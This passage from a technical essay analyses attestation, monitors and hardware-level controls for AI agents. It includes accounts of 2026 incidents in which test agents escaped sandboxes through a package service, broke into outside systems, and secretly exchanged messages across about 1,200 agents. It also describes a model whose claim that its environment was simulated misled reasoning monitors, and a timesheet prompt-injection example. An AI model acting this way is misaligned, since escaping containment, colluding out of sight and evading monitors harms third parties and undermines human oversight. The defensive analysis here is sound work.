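| Unknown program runs beside the agent | Argus may detect it | Only software inside the virtual machine can detect it |
| Network rules based on addresses | Work | Work |
| Investigation after an incident | The provider can examine the memory | The provider needs the customer's help |

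One possible compromise is to put the monitor inside the confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the agent, such as Omega's level 0. The monitor could read the agent's memory and send out only alerts, so the provider would learn about an unknown program without seeing any source code. Both the customer and the provider would have to trust the monitor, and each would want proof of which version was running.

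Another option is to give the DPU access to the protected memory. Abdollahi and colleagues expect an extension to CCA that will let a realm use a GPU securely, and a similar arrangement could work for a DPU. But if the provider runs the DPU, the provider's equipment gains the access the customer wanted to prevent. This option makes sense mainly when the customer controls the DPU or can check its software.

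The choice between encryption and introspection depends on whom the company distrusts. A company that runs its own agents on its own servers gains little from hiding their memory from itself and would probably benefit more from introspection. A hospital that rents servers to process patient records has a stronger reason to choose encryption, and should then run its own monitor inside the virtual machine. A provider that hosts a stranger's agent in encrypted memory is in the hardest position, because it can limit the agent's traffic or shut down the virtual machine but can't read the memory to find out what the agent was doing.

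## Attestation of the agent's software and policy

Attestation provides evidence, signed with a key that the hardware protects, of what a confidential virtual machine has loaded. A customer or provider can use this evidence to check which version of a monitor is running in the machine. Querying the monitor isn't enough, because a modified copy can return the same answer.

### Measured boot

As the machine starts, each component measures the next one before running it, by computing a cryptographic hash of its contents. These measurements are the first evidence for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory. It is called a root of trust because all the other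 checks depend on it working correctly.

The machine keeps the results in a register that software can't simply overwrite. On many PCs and servers this register is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, and Intel TDX has similar registers for each virtual machine. Software can only "extend" the register, an operation that the IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022) describes as a folding hash:

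new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values. The boot registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

A toy version of H shows how this works. Suppose H multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The table compares a normal start with one in which someone has changed the bootloader, so that its measurement is 41 instead of 40:

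| Step | Approved bootloader | Changed bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Add firmware (21) | 21 | 21 |
| Add bootloader (40 or 41) | 3 × 21 + 40 = 103, so 03 | 3 × 21 + 41 = 104, so 04 |
| Add kernel (15) | 3 × 3 + 15 = 24 | 3 × 4 + 15 = 27 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value differs because each result feeds into the next. The changed bootloader can't remove its own measurement because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. With this toy formula, the bootloader could still get back to 24 by falsely recording the kernel as 12. A real hash function such as SHA-256 prevents this because there is no known practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result.

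The register's final value can show that something has changed, but not what. The machine therefore also logs each measurement, and a checker can apply the extend rule to the log to confirm that it produces the register's value. According to the documentation for systemd, a set of programs that start and manage many Linux systems, several components may extend the same register, so no single measurement determines its final value. systemd's bootloader also measures the kernel's command line before the kernel runs. This measurement matters for agents because options on that line can turn off Linux security modules, including the ones that enforce an agent's limits.

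### A payroll key that depends on the policy

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Published in 2023 as RFC 9334, it names the roles in an attestation. One of its examples is an organisation that releases confidential data, such as payroll records, only to a system in an acceptable state. For a payroll agent, the roles could be:

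| RATS role | What it does | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential virtual machine that runs the agent |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against approved values | A service run by the company's security team |
| Relying party | Decides what access to give | The payroll service |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence | The processor's manufacturer |
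| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The team that builds the agent's software |

Suppose the agent's policy lets it read timesheets and make payments of up to $5,000. The payroll service issues an access key that lasts ten minutes, and only if the evidence includes the hash of this policy. The exchange could go as follows:

1. **Request.** The virtual machine creates a new pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key in its protected memory and sends the public key, K, to the payroll service.
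2. **Challenge.** The payroll service gets a nonce, N, from the verifier and passes it on. A nonce is an unpredictable number that the verifier uses only once.
3. **Measurement.** The virtual machine collects its register values. They cover the software it booted and the hash of the policy, which a small launcher program added before it loaded the policy and started the agent.
4. **Signature.** The hardware's attestation key signs the registers together with a short field that the virtual machine fills in:

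   evidence = Sign(registers, H(N ‖ K))

5. **Comparison.** The payroll service forwards the evidence to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificates, compares the registers with approved values, looks for the policy's hash on a list of approved policies, and recomputes H(N ‖ K).
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the verifier returns a signed result. The payroll service then applies its own rules, such as whether this agent needs access today, and issues the key.

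If someone raises the payment limit to $50,000, the policy's hash changes and the agent gets no key. Correcting a typo in a comment has the same effect, so the company has to approve every new version before using it. A hash also can't show that the policy is sensible, so if the security team approves a bad policy, the agent will still get its key.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model, because the relying party sends the evidence to the verifier, as an employer checks a job applicant's references. In their passport model, the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to several services. This saves work when an agent uses many services, but each service must decide how old a result it will accept.

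The nonce shows that the hardware signed the evidence after the challenge, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the machine's state may change immediately after the evidence is produced. The ten-minute limit restricts how long an outdated key stays useful. Renewing keys more often would probably add little overhead. When Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX, the system that would let regulators test an agent without seeing its model's weights, producing signed evidence from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU took about 4 milliseconds, not counting the network and the verifier's work.

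### Binding the key and the connection

If the evidence left out the public key K, an attacker running a modified agent elsewhere could pass the payroll service's challenge to a genuine machine and present that machine's valid evidence as their own. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require evidence to be securely tied to the environment it describes. Here, the verifier confirms that the signed field contains K, and the payroll service issues an access key that works only for the holder of the matching private key.

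The payroll service also has to check on every connection that the agent holds the private key. Many access keys are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, so a thief could use a stolen one from any computer until it expired. The service can prevent this with mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove that they hold their private keys.

The encrypted connection also has to end inside the confidential virtual machine. If it ended at a proxy on the host, whoever ran the proxy could change the bank account number in a payment request after it left the attested software.

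This requirement conflicts with DOCA Tower, the proxy on NVIDIA's network cards that decrypts agents' traffic to inspect it. Tower doesn't have the agent's private key, so it can't complete the connection to the payroll service in the agent's place. The operator could exempt payroll traffic from inspection, or the payroll service could accept connections from Tower after also checking evidence from the network card. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay describe a procedure for checking the firmware and software of network devices that have a TPM or equivalent hardware in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*.

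If the model runs on a GPU, the verifier needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, and proof that the two belong to the same system. Otherwise a dishonest provider could present evidence from a protected GPU while running the model on an unprotected one.

### Standards for evidence and identity

A payroll service that checks agents from several suppliers needs to agree on an attestation format with those suppliers. *The Entity Attestation Token*, a proposed IETF standard from 2025, defines a signed token for claims about a device or its software. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, an IETF draft from May 2026, sets out a common vocabulary for the verifier's conclusions, and *EAT Attestation Results*, another IETF draft from the same month, defines a token to carry them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites both drafts and proposes combining the RATS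 roles with packages of evidence about an agent's actions.

These formats are for attestation in general. A token can carry an agent's policy hash, but the supplier and the payroll service still have to agree on what the hash covers, such as whether it includes the developer's instructions to the model or only the rules that the kernel enforces.

Work on agent identity mostly concerns how an agent shows who it belongs to and what it may access, which is a different problem from attestation. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, recommend SPIFFE, an existing standard that gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. They also report that the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on software and agent identity in 2026. Google's Agent2Agent protocol has each agent publish an "agent card" that lists its abilities and how to authenticate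 to it.

An identity credential of this kind shows who holds a key. Unless the issuer checks attestation evidence before issuing the credential, a modified agent with access to the key can use the same identity. Some research systems link identity to attestation. According to *AI Identity* (2026), CrossGuard ties each agent's identity to its TEE and lets TEEs from Intel and AMD check each other.

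### Four separate claims

A successful attestation can easily sound like proof that an agent is safe. *AI Identity*, for example, describes it as proof that an agent is running specific code "in an uncompromised environment", which goes too far, because an attacker may have exploited a bug in the approved code after the machine measured it. It helps to separate four claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can be false anyway |
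|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | A signature that traces back to the manufacturer | An attacker has obtained a signing key |
| The approved code loaded | Registers that match the approved values | The registers are right about what loaded, but an attacker has since taken control of it |
| The approved policy is active | The policy's hash, recorded by a launcher that the verifier trusts | The launcher failed to install a rule, or someone changed the rules in memory |
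| The agent will behave acceptably | None from attestation | The agent does something harmful that the policy allows |

KNOX illustrates the gap between loading a policy and enforcing it. For each user request, KNOX works out which system calls and files the agent's tools need, and uses seccomp and Landlock to block the rest. The processor's signed evidence covers the kernel the virtual machine booted and the list of permitted operations. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't directly cover the filters KNOX installs, so it can't show on its own that they are in place.

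One proposal is to extend a measurement register with the filters themselves. ContractWarden, a Linux system that enforces limits a person has confirmed, already reads its rules back from the kernel before it lets an agent start. A launcher that did both the measurement and the readback would give the verifier better evidence, although someone with control of the kernel could still change the rules later.

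### Text that arrives after the measurement

Even perfect evidence about the policy wouldn't show how the agent will behave. What a model writes next depends on its weights and on all the text in its context:

next output = model(weights, instructions + memory + user's request + tool results)

The machine can measure the weights and the developer's instructions before the agent starts, but not the text the agent receives later. Suppose an employee adds a note to a timesheet falsely saying that the payroll department has approved 20 extra hours. The agent relies on the note and sends a payment of $2,400, which is within the $5,000 limit. The payment is wrong even though the hardware is genuine, the approved code is running and the policy is active.

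Memory can cause the same problem over a longer period. If the agent saves the false approval in its notes, it may overpay the employee again next month, on a freshly started machine that passes every check.

The machine could measure this text too, by extending a register with a hash of each text the agent reads. An investigator could then confirm exactly what the agent had read. But the verifier would have no approved value to compare with the measurement, because each week's timesheets are new. Someone would have to judge whether the text was safe, because a hash doesn't show that.

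*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests to both the software and the actions of agents on supercomputers. It checks whether an agent's actions so far fit limits derived from its authorised job. This can reveal misbehaviour that a start-up check would miss, but only after the agent has acted, and only if the misbehaviour breaks one of the limits, which the $2,400 payment might not do.

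### KNOX: a signed record for regulators

A signed log records what the agent did after the machine was measured. The EU's AI Act says that authorities must provide written proof of what took place in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of an AI system before its release. Duddu and colleagues designed KNOX to produce evidence that regulators in several countries can check independently. The system records each proposed tool call, the monitor's decision and the result as an entry in a chain:

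c(i) = H(c(i−1) ‖ entry number ‖ H(entry i))

KNOX chains its log entries with essentially the same extend rule, so deleting, editing or reordering an entry changes the final value. But anyone could write a false log and compute a matching chain, so the hardware also has to sign the final value. When several agents work in parallel, KNOX adds a second hash that covers which agent performed which branch of the work, so nobody can remove one agent's record undetected.

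A regulator who receives the log checks the signatures from Intel and NVIDIA, recomputes the chain, and confirms that every permitted tool call matched the plan. The log includes a hash of each model's weights, so the regulator can tell, without seeing the weights, whether the developer swapped models.

KNOX keeps its overhead below 1% partly by having the virtual machine create its own signing key, which the hardware certifies once. A signature with this key takes about 0.1 milliseconds, while one from the hardware takes about 4 milliseconds.

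The log is reliable evidence that the monitor made a decision, but the decision may have been wrong. To check whether a disclosure of personal data complies with European or US privacy law, KNOX asks a language model. The model's accuracy varied with the agent being tested:

| Model running the agent | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
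| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, almost one unlawful disclosure in five got through, and the log would carry a valid signature that recorded each one as compliant.

The log also covers only what the monitor can observe. Duddu and colleagues say regulators can use the log to confirm that an agent made no network connection, or that KNOX blocked and recorded any attempt. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own description, in which the monitor can't observe system calls made inside a running tool and the hardware doesn't directly attest to the filters that would block those calls.

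Duddu and colleagues assume that an attacker can plant malicious text in outside sources but can't alter the user's original request, and that nobody has physical access to the server. They treat the host's operating system and hypervisor as untrusted, but acknowledge that timing and other side channels could still leak information.

A developer who runs the test on its own server can also influence the result by stopping the virtual machine partway through, which causes KNOX to lose the log for that run. The developer could presumably abandon a run that was going badly and try again. A regulator could prevent this by issuing the test requests itself and asking for a log, or an explanation, for each one.

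### Vet Your Agent: proof that the host didn't fake the output

KNOX needs the agent and its model to run on hardware that supports attestation. But many agents call a model through a company's API and can't get attestation evidence from that company's servers. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025; later published at AsiaCCS 2026) addresses this case. It aims to let anyone check that an output came from a particular agent, even if the person hosting the agent is dishonest. It cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

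In the VET system, each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the method for checking each one. The agent's ID is the hash of this document, so changing the model or adding a tool creates a new ID.

VET uses Web Proofs to check calls to the model. The host and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the model's provider. Neither can complete it alone, and the notary can't read the messages. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the conversation. The host can then reveal selected parts to a verifier while hiding its access key and private prompts. The verifier also checks that the host built the request and interpreted the reply using the code listed in the identity document.

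A lower-overhead option is to send requests through a proxy that runs in a TEE, reads the requests, and signs a record. Grigor and colleagues recommend this for public data such as market prices, because a flaw in the TEE could expose any data that passes through the proxy.

They measured the time for one exchange with a 500-byte request and a 1 KB reply:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
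|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times the direct call, which holds for the first message. By the 32nd message, it was above three times for four of the five models and almost eight times for the smallest. The overhead grows because the host resends the whole conversation with each message.

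Coding agents would have more difficulty because they often take many more than 32 turns. Grigor and colleagues ran notaries that could handle only 64 KB in each direction per session, less than many coding agents send in one request. They suggest summarising older messages to keep the conversation short.

The method is better suited to infrequent, important decisions. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that took 5.8 seconds per decision with Web Proofs and 4.2 seconds through a TEE proxy. A few extra seconds hardly matter for an agent that trades occasionally.

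VET's guarantee depends on the notary following the protocol and keeping its signing key safe. Running the notary in a TEE gave some protection against a dishonest notary and made a 32-message session about 12% slower. The guarantee also depends on the model's provider, because a Web Proof establishes only that the provider's server returned a certain reply. The proof is still valid if the provider quietly substitutes a cheaper model.

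VET doesn't stop the host from choosing which outputs to reveal. Models often give different answers to the same question, so a host who wants the trading agent to buy a particular asset could ask repeatedly and publish only an answer that recommends it, with a genuine proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that a host could also present an old proof as new. A nonce or a trusted timestamp would help with old proofs. To detect hidden attempts, the verifier would need a count of every request, kept by someone other than the host.

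## What enforcement below the agent can and cannot decide

Even if attestation has confirmed that the right monitor is running with the right policy, and no agent can tamper with the monitor or bypass it, the monitor still can't enforce some rules. Fred Schneider worked out which ones in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), for monitors that follow a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most other operating-system and hardware controls work this way.

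### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

A monitor of this kind has only one run of the program to go on, and only the part that has happened so far. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to what the program might have done in another run.
2. Nothing the program does later can repair a violation. The monitor can't wait to find out whether the program will make amends, because the program might end first.
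3. Every violation happens after a finite number of steps, so there is a definite point at which to stop the program.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. If σ is a run and σ[..i] is its first i steps, then for a safety property:

if σ breaks the rule, then for some i, every run that begins with σ[..i] also breaks it

"Never write outside the project folder" is a safety property because the first write outside the folder permanently violates it. Schneider's example, "no sending after reading a file", is also a safety property. The monitor needs one bit of memory to enforce it, to record whether the program has read a file.

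Stopping an agent cannot enforce a rule that requires it to do something, such as notify the customer whenever it changes an order. The agent might still send the message later, so there is no definite point at which it has broken the rule, and stopping it would only prevent it from sending the message.

A deadline sets a definite point at which a rule is broken but doesn't make the rule enforceable. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Linux has the same division between hooks that can refuse an operation and tracepoints that only report it.

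### Why secrecy is harder

Many companies mainly want to stop an agent from leaking information, and this rule fails the first condition. Suppose a confidential file records whether a company is planning a merger. A program reads the file and later publishes an ordinary build report at either 3 pm or 4 pm. Here are three versions of the program:

| Program | Report time if a merger is planned | Report time if not | Does the time reveal the plan? |
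|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3 pm | 3 pm | No |
| Signalling | 3 pm | 4 pm | Yes |
| Random | 3 pm or 4 pm, by coin toss | 3 pm or 4 pm, by coin toss | No |

Suppose a merger is planned and the report comes out at 3 pm. All three programs can produce this run, so a monitor can't determine from the run whether the program leaked anything. That depends on what the program would have done if the file's contents had been different.

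No test of single runs can accept the random program and reject the signalling program. The random program keeps the secret, so the test must accept all four of its possible runs. Those four include both of the signalling program's runs, so the test would accept them too, even though that program leaks. Schneider cites McLean's 1994 proof of the general result.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. If it blocks all sending after a program reads the file, neither the signalling program nor the two harmless ones can publish their reports. Schneider notes that all monitors of this kind that claim to control information flow enforce some stricter rule. The labels in ActPlane and ContractWarden work this way, which is why they sometimes block harmless work.

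A tool that analyses a program's code before the program runs can check all of its possible runs at once. This works for some ordinary programs, but not yet for large language models.

### Monitors that change actions

Later researchers studied "edit automata", which model monitors that can also suppress a program's action or insert one of their own. They proved that these monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

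A rule might require a bank transfer to update both accounts or neither. The first update alone violates the rule, but the second would correct the violation, so the rule fails Schneider's second condition. A monitor that can only stop the program would have to refuse the first update, and therefore every transfer. A monitor that can edit actions can hold back the first update until the program requests the second, then carry out both. If the second request never comes, neither account changes.

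Holding back an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. An agent can keep working while the monitor holds back a file's publication, but it can't continue if the monitor holds back a database query whose result it needs.

Editing can also close some leaks. In the merger example, a monitor could hold every report until 5 pm, so that the sending time would reveal nothing. But the monitor observes only one run, so it can't detect leaks in general. Someone has to identify each way of leaking before the monitor can block it, and the signalling program could also use the report's wording or length.

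### The observation limit

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives every step that matters to the rule. A real layer receives much less. Write o(r) for everything a layer observes about a run r. If the layer follows fixed rules, then for any two runs:

if o(r₁) = o(r₂), then decision(r₁) = decision(r₂)

If the policy permits r₁ and forbids r₂, the layer must either allow r₂ or block r₁. This states the semantic gap more exactly. Moving the check to faster or better-protected hardware doesn't change it, but extra information, such as ActPlane's labels for earlier file reads, can.

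Schneider noted that policies written in terms of files, processes and other operating-system objects often only approximate what people want. He also warned that a rule about sending works only if its author has identified every way to send, including ones "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

### A customer file in a code push

Suppose a company lets a coding agent read customer records to investigate bugs, and lets it push code to the company's `shop` repository on an outside code host. Company policy forbids sending customer data to that host. The agent gets a report of wrong invoice totals and copies `customers.csv` into the tests folder to reproduce the problem. It fixes the bug, commits everything in the project and runs `git push`. There is no attacker, and the agent has permission for each separate step.

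| Layer | Information about the push | How it could refuse | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The command, the user's request and the agent's earlier steps | List the files in the commit and ask a person | Interruptions |
| Kernel | Which programs opened the file, and that Git made a connection | Label the file and block any process that the label reaches | Later, harmless pushes fail too |
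| Decrypting proxy | The repository, the type of request and the packed files | Unpack the files and search for customer data | Made-up test data can look real |
| Packet filter | The host's address, the port, the timing and the amount of data | Block the code host or limit the size of uploads | No pushes, or no large ones |

The harness has the best chance of detecting the mistake, because it can compare the file's name with the user's request. It is also the easiest to bypass by accident, for example if the agent runs the push from a script.

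The kernel handles the push however the agent starts it, but it can't search the data for customers' names because Git compresses and encrypts the data before passing it to the kernel's network functions. The kernel needs labels to distinguish this push from any other, and can then refuse the connection because Git has read a protected file. The label also passes to Git's records of the commit, so the kernel would probably refuse the agent's next push even after the agent had undone the mistake. Blocking access to `customers.csv` from the start would avoid this, but then the agent couldn't use the real records to find the bug.

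The push is going to the right repository, so a proxy that decrypts it and checks only the destination would allow it. To check the contents, the proxy has to unpack Git's compressed format. Git often sends only the differences from files the host already has, so the proxy may also need its own copy of the repository. It could then compare each file's hash with a list of protected files, but deleting one row from `customers.csv` would change the hash, so the edited copy would not match. Searching for patterns such as email addresses would catch the edited copy, but it would also flag many test files that contain invented customers.

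A packet filter has the least information. A push containing 20 MB of customer records looks much like one containing 20 MB of product photographs. The hypervisor has similarly little information unless it also examines the virtual machine's memory. Encrypting memory doesn't help, because it doesn't restrict what the agent sends.

Pushing `customers.csv` is wrong only because its rows describe real people. If the file contained 50 invented customers, the same push would be fine, and the two cases could look identical at every layer, including the harness. Someone who knows where the file came from has to label it confidential, and several layers could then act on the label.

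A company could also have the agent push to an internal repository, where a scanner unpacks each change and a person approves it before it goes to the outside host. This is an editing monitor, since it holds an action back and releases it later. The review delays each release, but the agent can keep working in the meantime.

### Would lower-level controls have prevented the 2026 incidents?

NVIDIA cites the 2026 breakouts as a reason for its safety platform, but the companies' own reports describe three rather different cases:

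- In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test reached the internet through an internal service and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.
- In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models taking hacking tests broke into real organisations' systems because the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.
- In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

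The next table gives a rough assessment of what would have helped:

| Incident | Stronger sandbox | Better policy | Tighter credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably not enough | Yes, if it limited the internal service too | Partly |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Very little on Anthropic's side |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Perhaps, with a list of permitted targets | Unclear |

**OpenAI.** One result supports low-level enforcement. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and the network controls refused. The agent then got out through a service for installing software packages. The sandbox was allowed to use this service, and the service had its own internet access. The agent's real reach was therefore wider than its own network rules:

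reach(agent) = what it may contact directly ∪ what it can make permitted services contact

A stronger sandbox would have kept the agent off the surrounding virtual machine, but agents could already use the package service from inside the sandbox. Strict limits on the service's own connections would have been more useful. After the incident, OpenAI moved these workloads into microVMs, initially blocked all their outbound traffic and removed the package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets a goal that no single compromise should give an agent unauthorised internet access.

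METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents also used the package service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They needed only the permissions for installing packages, so a check on permissions alone would not have distinguished the forbidden messages from the permitted installations. The designers also hadn't listed the package service as a way to send messages, the kind of omission Schneider had warned about.

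Tighter credentials would have only partly helped. The agents' first message board, in May, relied on a login that OpenAI had given to many workloads. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving that login to new workloads and restricted the requests they could make, but within days agents had built another board that, according to OpenAI, needed no login.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network scanning. Staff traced it to agents misusing the package service but advised that the test didn't need to stop. METR did not check OpenAI's report or its fixes, so OpenAI is the only source for what the network controls did.

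Controls above the operating system might have made a large difference. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But making a compromise 100 times less likely does not rule it out. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and any agent that found a way out could tell the others.

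Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the models used an open path to the internet, which neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about, so they didn't have to break out of anything. A microVM or a DPU with the same mistaken setting would also have let the traffic through, because hardware enforces whatever rules it is given. An ordinary firewall with the right setting would have blocked it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

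A policy prover could have caught the mistake only if someone had given it an accurate description of the network. Trying to connect to the internet from inside the test machine is simpler and checks the real system. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to keep the keys for the model's API outside the environment. Keeping the keys outside is sensible but would not have prevented the incidents, because the models got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords and unprotected services.

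The Anthropic incidents are also one of the better arguments for simple network rules. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed this incident because they accepted the reasoning too. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch it. A packet filter doesn't process the model's reasoning, so that reasoning can't change which traffic the filter allows.

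Low-level records could also have helped the investigation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for signs of trouble and later found that it had missed a set of runs with internet access. A log of outbound connections, kept outside the test machines, would probably have identified those runs more directly.

In the UK AI Security Institute case, the testers had permitted internet access, so blocking it would have been the wrong policy for the test. A list of permitted targets might have helped, but if a test needs the open internet, a network rule can't easily distinguish visiting a website from attacking it.

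### Can a coarse limit cap the damage?

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* concedes that "policy can still be wrong" and that an agent can move data out through a service it is allowed to use. Defenders of low-level enforcement can reply that a control doesn't need to understand an agent's intentions to be useful. If the limit holds, then:

worst possible loss = the largest loss that any permitted series of actions can cause

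Schneider's theory supports this reply. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than the intended one also enforces the intended one. Several monitors together enforce all their rules, so each can contribute a simple limit. He also notes that a stricter rule may block acceptable runs, and that the strictest possible rule blocks every run.

In the customer-file example, the company could give the agent 50 records with altered names and addresses instead of all 200,000. A bad push could then expose at most 50 altered records, whether a mistake, a malicious document or a flaw in the model caused it. No layer would have to recognise customer data, so the company would avoid a classifier's false alarms. NVIDIA recommends such data for agents that use approved services before production, along with short-lived identities and limits on request rates and spending.

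Limiting the number of records works because that number is a reasonable measure of the harm. Other limits are based on quantities that don't track the harm. For example, neither a daily cap on uploads nor a speed limit protects a password. In one incident that Anthropic reported, Mythos 5 published a single malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. Preventing that kind of harm depends on whether the agent can publish anything at all.

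A limit on each agent may also be too loose for a group. If 1,200 agents are each allowed to upload 1 MB a day, together they can upload 1.2 GB a day. The agents in the OpenAI incident pooled their discoveries, so an operator should also set a limit for the whole group. That limit has to cover whatever the agents can get other services to do for them.

The hardest part is probably keeping the limit in place once it interferes with the agent's work. OpenAI's sandbox included a package service because some tasks needed software, and other workloads needed web browsing. Each exception may be reasonable, but it raises the worst possible loss, which someone then has to recalculate.

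The damage-cap argument is therefore strongest for agents that can work with copied or altered data and don't need to publish anything. A company can give such an agent a lot of freedom within tight limits. The argument is much weaker for an agent that has to email customers, release software or move the real customer database to a new supplier. The agent moving the database needs access to all 200,000 records and permission to send them to an outside company, so any limit loose enough for the job also allows a very large leak. A network rule can restrict the agent to the new supplier's address, but a person or program that understands the task still has to check that the right data is going to the right account.

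## Who has to be trusted when policy depends on silicon

A network rule that lets an agent contact only one supplier takes a single entry in a DPU's tables. An operator who relies on this rule has to trust the DPU's circuits, several layers of software, and everyone who can manage the DPU or sign its updates.

### What a DPU rule depends on

A DPU starts in stages, beginning with the boot ROM, a small program in read-only memory that checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. Chips of this kind usually check the signing key against a fingerprint stored in fuses, which are bits that the manufacturer or owner can set but never reset. The firmware then checks the next stage, and so on up to the DPU's operating system, which starts the proxy and loads the policy.

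The signatures show that the holder of the signing key approved the software. They normally don't cover the policy, because the operator writes it and changes it often. A card that runs only signed software can therefore still enforce a rule that an intruder added.

| Part | Can an update change it? | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | No | Build in a way past every other check |
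| Boot ROM | No | Start altered firmware |
| Fuses that identify the boot key | Only in one direction | Make the chip accept another signer |
| Manufacturer's signing key | Sometimes, if the chip has fuses for a replacement | Sign altered firmware that many cards would accept |
| Firmware | Yes | Change how the card handles packets and memory |
| DPU's operating system | Yes | Rewrite the switch's tables and read the proxy's memory |
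| Proxy and policy program | Yes | Let forbidden requests through and read decrypted text |
| Policy store | Yes, as part of normal work | Loosen the rules |
| Management network | Yes | Reach the tools that install software and rules |
| Administrators | The operator can replace them | Use any of those tools |

Once a card has shipped, nobody can repair its circuits or boot ROM, and an intruder can't alter them remotely either. An operator may be able to fix a bug within hours in a part that accepts updates, such as the proxy, but anyone who takes over the update process can add a bug just as quickly.

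An update also achieves little if an attacker can reinstall the old version, which still has a valid signature. Many chips prevent this by using fuses as a counter and accepting firmware only if

firmware version ≥ number of fuses burned

After installing a firmware fix, the operator burns one more fuse, and the chip rejects the old version from then on. The operator can't undo this, so if the new firmware is also faulty, the only remedy is an even newer version.

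The last rows of the table are probably the easiest to attack, because an intruder with an administrator's password doesn't need a flaw in the chip. Server management firmware has also had serious flaws. Eclypsium's *Securing supply chains for GenAI models and hardware* describes one in the management controller of NVIDIA's DGX servers, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It could have let a remote attacker install a lasting back door without logging in.

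In Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company and NVIDIA showed that an attacker with network access to a server's DPU or management controller could alter a running model's answers if the operator had turned off certain protections. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, an NVIDIA spokesperson said NVIDIA had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium said the effectiveness of such controls "depends on how they are configured and used."

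Eclypsium sells tools for checking firmware, so it benefits from concern about the problem, while NVIDIA benefits when customers are reassured. Both companies accept that the attack is possible on a badly configured server. Argus requires operators to relax the IOMMU, the best-known memory protection of this type, on the host, so an operator who installs Argus should ask NVIDIA which protection replaces it.

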